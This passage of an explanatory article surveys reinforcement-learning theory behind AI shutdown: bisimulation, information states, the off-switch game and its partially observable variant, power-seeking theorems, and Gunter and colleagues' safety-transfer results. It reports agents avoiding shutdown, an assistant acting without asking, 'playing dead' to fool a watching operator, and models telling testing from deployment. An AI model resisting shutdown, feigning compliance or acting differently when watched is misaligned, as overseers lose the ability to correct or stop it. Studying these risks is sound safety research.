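One such connection is bisimulation, which identifies states that a model can merge without losing anything relevant to the rewards. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a,

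- the rewards are equal: R(s, a) = R(t, a);
- the probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states is the same from s as from t.

Echchahed and Castro give the colour of buildings as an example of a detail that is irrelevant to a driving agent. With 20 buildings, each in one of five colours, a full description distinguishes 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions of the same traffic situation. If the colours affect neither the traffic nor the reward, these versions are all bisimilar, and a theorem about the model that merges them also holds for the original.

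Exact bisimulation is fragile, because a difference of 0.001 in one reward is enough to separate two states. Researchers therefore also use a distance:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) ]

W is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the distribution over next states from s into the one from t, with d as the distance between states. The definition of d is circular because W depends on d, but it has a unique solution. The optimal values of two states differ by at most d/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9, states at a distance of 0.01 differ in value by at most 0.1.

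### Compressing a history

Bisimulation compares states, which an agent with partial observations doesn't see. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, instead ask when a summary of the agent's history can replace the history. They call the summary z an information state if it meets two conditions for every history h and action a:

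- It predicts the reward as well as the full history does: E[r | h, a] = E[r | z, a].
- It predicts its own next value as well as the full history does: Pr(z' | h, a) = Pr(z' | z, a).

A planner can then use z as the state of an MDP and still find an optimal policy. The belief is an information state, but there may be simpler ones. Suppose the wear on a factory machine can be seen only by inspecting it. The machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then form an information state. Unlike the belief, this summary can be calculated without knowing the wear rates, so an agent can use it while still learning them.

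A learned memory will meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε be the largest error in the predicted reward, and δ the largest error in the predicted distribution of the next summary, measured in total variation distance. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest values that the approximate model assigns to any summary. The resulting policy then loses at most

2(ε + γBδ) / (1 − γ)

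compared with the best policy that uses the full history. In each step, the wrong reward contributes at most ε, and the wrong distribution shifts the expected future value by at most Bδ. Adding up the discounted errors gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The factor 2 is there because the model may underrate the best policy and also overrate the one it chooses.

For long tasks, the bound guarantees a small loss only if predictions are very accurate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100. Even with perfect reward predictions, δ must be below about 1 in 20,000 to guarantee a loss of at most 1.

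The tiger problem shows how pessimistic the bound can be. Suppose the agent tracks the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right, using a counter limited to the range −3 to 3. After 100 growls from the left and then six from the right, the counter is at −3, although the true difference is 94. The agent expects a reward of about −99 for opening the right-hand door, but the true expected reward is about 10, so ε is about 109. With γ = 0.95, the bound allows a loss of roughly 4,600, which is more than the 2,200 difference between the best and worst possible returns.

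In fact the agent loses nothing, because it opens a door as soon as the lead reaches two and so never produces such a history. The bound is uninformative because it covers every possible history, including those the agent's policy avoids.

### Why the bound is hard to check for a neural network

To find ε and δ for a driving agent's memory, an engineer would need the true probabilities of what happens next after each history. A long sequence of camera images almost never occurs twice, so nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting. The engineer can measure the average prediction error on test drives, but a low average does not rule out a large maximum. If the network is completely wrong on one history in 1,000 and perfect on the rest, its average error is 0.001 while δ is 1.

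The guarantee would be easier to check if it covered only histories that the agent is likely to meet. But an opponent may then steer the agent towards unlikely histories, as the trained adversaries did with KataGo.

An attacker who can falsify observations can search for those on which the memory's predictions are worst. Even a perfect information state doesn't help if it describes the system without the attacker, as with the two false growls in the tiger problem.

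Worst-case versions of the theory replace probabilities with the set of outcomes that could occur, which can include those caused by limited interference. They still require the condition to hold everywhere. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) states it for every history, action and time. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) describes its learning example as "a toy problem" and leaves neural architectures for realistic tasks to later work.

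Echchahed and Castro recommend that nearby internal representations have similar values. This makes learning easier, but a small change to an image can still move the representation a long way.

### The off-switch game

Hidden information can also overturn a conclusion in a model small enough to solve by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but isn't sure what the human wants. It is considering an action worth U to the human, and it has three options:

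- It can act at once, which gives U.
- It can wait. The human then either allows the action, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U = 10 and 0.4 to U = −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows U allows the action when U is 10 and blocks it when U is −5, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U. U is a state hidden from the robot, and the human's decision is an observation that reveals its sign.

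The result depends on the human choosing well. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 8q, so the robot should act at once when q is above 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. An attacker who always makes good actions look bad to the human, and bad ones good, raises q to 1, which makes waiting worth −2. A robot that is certain U is 10 has no reason to risk human error by waiting.

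Later work changed the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as a game in which one player's message carries information that the other lacks. It again notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is very sure what the human wants and considers the human irrational.

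### When the human doesn't know everything the assistant knows

In the original game the human is missing nothing that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep the human perfectly rational. In their main example, an AI assistant has obtained some code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only whether the code is of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

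| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code gives 0. If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0, running the code gives 3 or −5, an average of −1, so the person blocks it. On version 2.0, running it gives −1 or 5, an average of 2, so the person allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

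In the best plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only if the code is modern. The person still blocks on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0. The payoff is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Always deferring is no longer optimal, even though the person is rational and both want the same outcome.

Using beliefs as states works for a POMDP because one agent holds the whole history. It doesn't restore the original result here, because two parties hold different information and must act on different beliefs. The original result holds again if the assistant can report the type of code before anyone acts. The person can then make every decision correctly, for a payoff of 2, and the assistant can always wait.

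More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human knows about the state, the assistant can always defer in optimal play, even when the human doesn't know the full state. If the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to always wait, which gives a payoff of 1. If the human sees the full version number, the best plan gives a payoff of 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. Limited communication can also make the assistant defer less.

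Acting without permission isn't harmful in this model, since it raises the payoff that the human and the assistant share. Garber and colleagues worry that the payoff may not capture everything the human values. If it doesn't, an assistant that maximises it may avoid being switched off when the human would object. They also assume a single round and free human feedback, and they leave open how often such examples arise in practice. The counterexample still refutes the general claim that uncertainty about a rational human's preferences is enough to make an assistant defer.

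### Do optimal agents avoid shutdown?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many finite MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue, and if it continues it can choose between two final states, A and B, where it stays forever. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to shutdown, A and B. Four of them give the highest reward to A or B, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in two-thirds of cases. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of two, it avoids shutdown in 99% of cases.

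The proof uses a symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes continuing best. Among all rearrangements of the rewards, continuing is therefore best at least as often as shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V(s) − R(s)]

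V(s) is the optimal value of s under a given reward function, and subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for being in s. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between A and B has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

Hiding information can remove this advantage. Suppose the agent cannot tell which action leads to A and which to B, so it ends up in either with equal probability. Because it can no longer choose the better of the two, continuing beats shutdown only half the time under uniform random rewards. The power of continuing then falls to 1/2, the same as that of shutdown.

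The choice of states matters too, because the theorem depends on how many there are. If the designer distinguishes ten ways of being switched off and lets the agent choose among them, there are ten shutdown states against two alternatives, and most reward functions now favour shutdown. Adding states is therefore harmless only if it doesn't change the balance between the groups being compared.

Exact optimality seems less important. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. Their result requires the decision-maker to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If the second set is larger in the relevant sense, most parameter settings lead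 to outcomes in that set.

Neither theorem establishes how likely a particular trained agent is to resist shutdown. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. They also note that most real tasks are partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to generalise.

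### Does safe behaviour survive a small change?

Gunter and colleagues start from the opposite case, in which the reward function is known and good policies do shut down. They call an MDP safe if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a shutdown state in at most N steps on average. They then ask whether a slightly different MDP is also safe, such as the real environment where a developer deploys an agent after testing it in a model.

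The shutdown guarantee carries over to a new MDP if it is close enough to the original in bisimulation distance and no non-shutdown state in it is too similar to a shutdown state. Every policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new MDP then shuts down in at most N + 1 steps on average. This is compatible with the results on power-seeking, because those concern most reward functions, and here the developer has chosen a reward function because it leads to shutdown.

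The second condition rules out what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. Suppose every route to shutdown in the new environment leads instead to a state where the agent does nothing, but from which it can escape with probability 0.001 per step, for a tiny reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this state is at most about 0.01 away from real shutdown. But the agent stays there for an average of 1,000 steps and then resumes its activities, so it never shuts down. An operator who watched for 100 steps would have about a 90% chance of seeing no difference.

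The theorem is difficult to apply to a deep agent. It doesn't give the maximum distance allowed between the two MDPs in a given case, and that distance may be extremely small. In the worst case, comparing two models with 1,000 states and ten actions each takes on the order of 10^17 operations. The definition of safety is also weak, because an agent that resists shutdown for a while and then complies can still meet it.

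A second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a language model. It doesn't require the policy to be optimal, and it doesn't use the bisimulation distance. It limits how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the environment changes, and the limit depends on how slowly the agent approaches shutdown. If about 1% of the remaining runs end at each step and there is one shutdown state, a change of size x can lower the probability by up to 10,100x, provided x is small enough. A change of 0.00001 could therefore lower it by about ten percentage points.

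The size of a change includes the product of how far the model's internal representations move, the number of states, and a limit on how sharply the policy reacts to that movement. Gunter and colleagues warn that the policy's sensitivity may be too large for a useful guarantee. They also expect more capable models to distinguish testing from deployment more clearly, which would move the two sets of representations further apart and weaken the guarantee.
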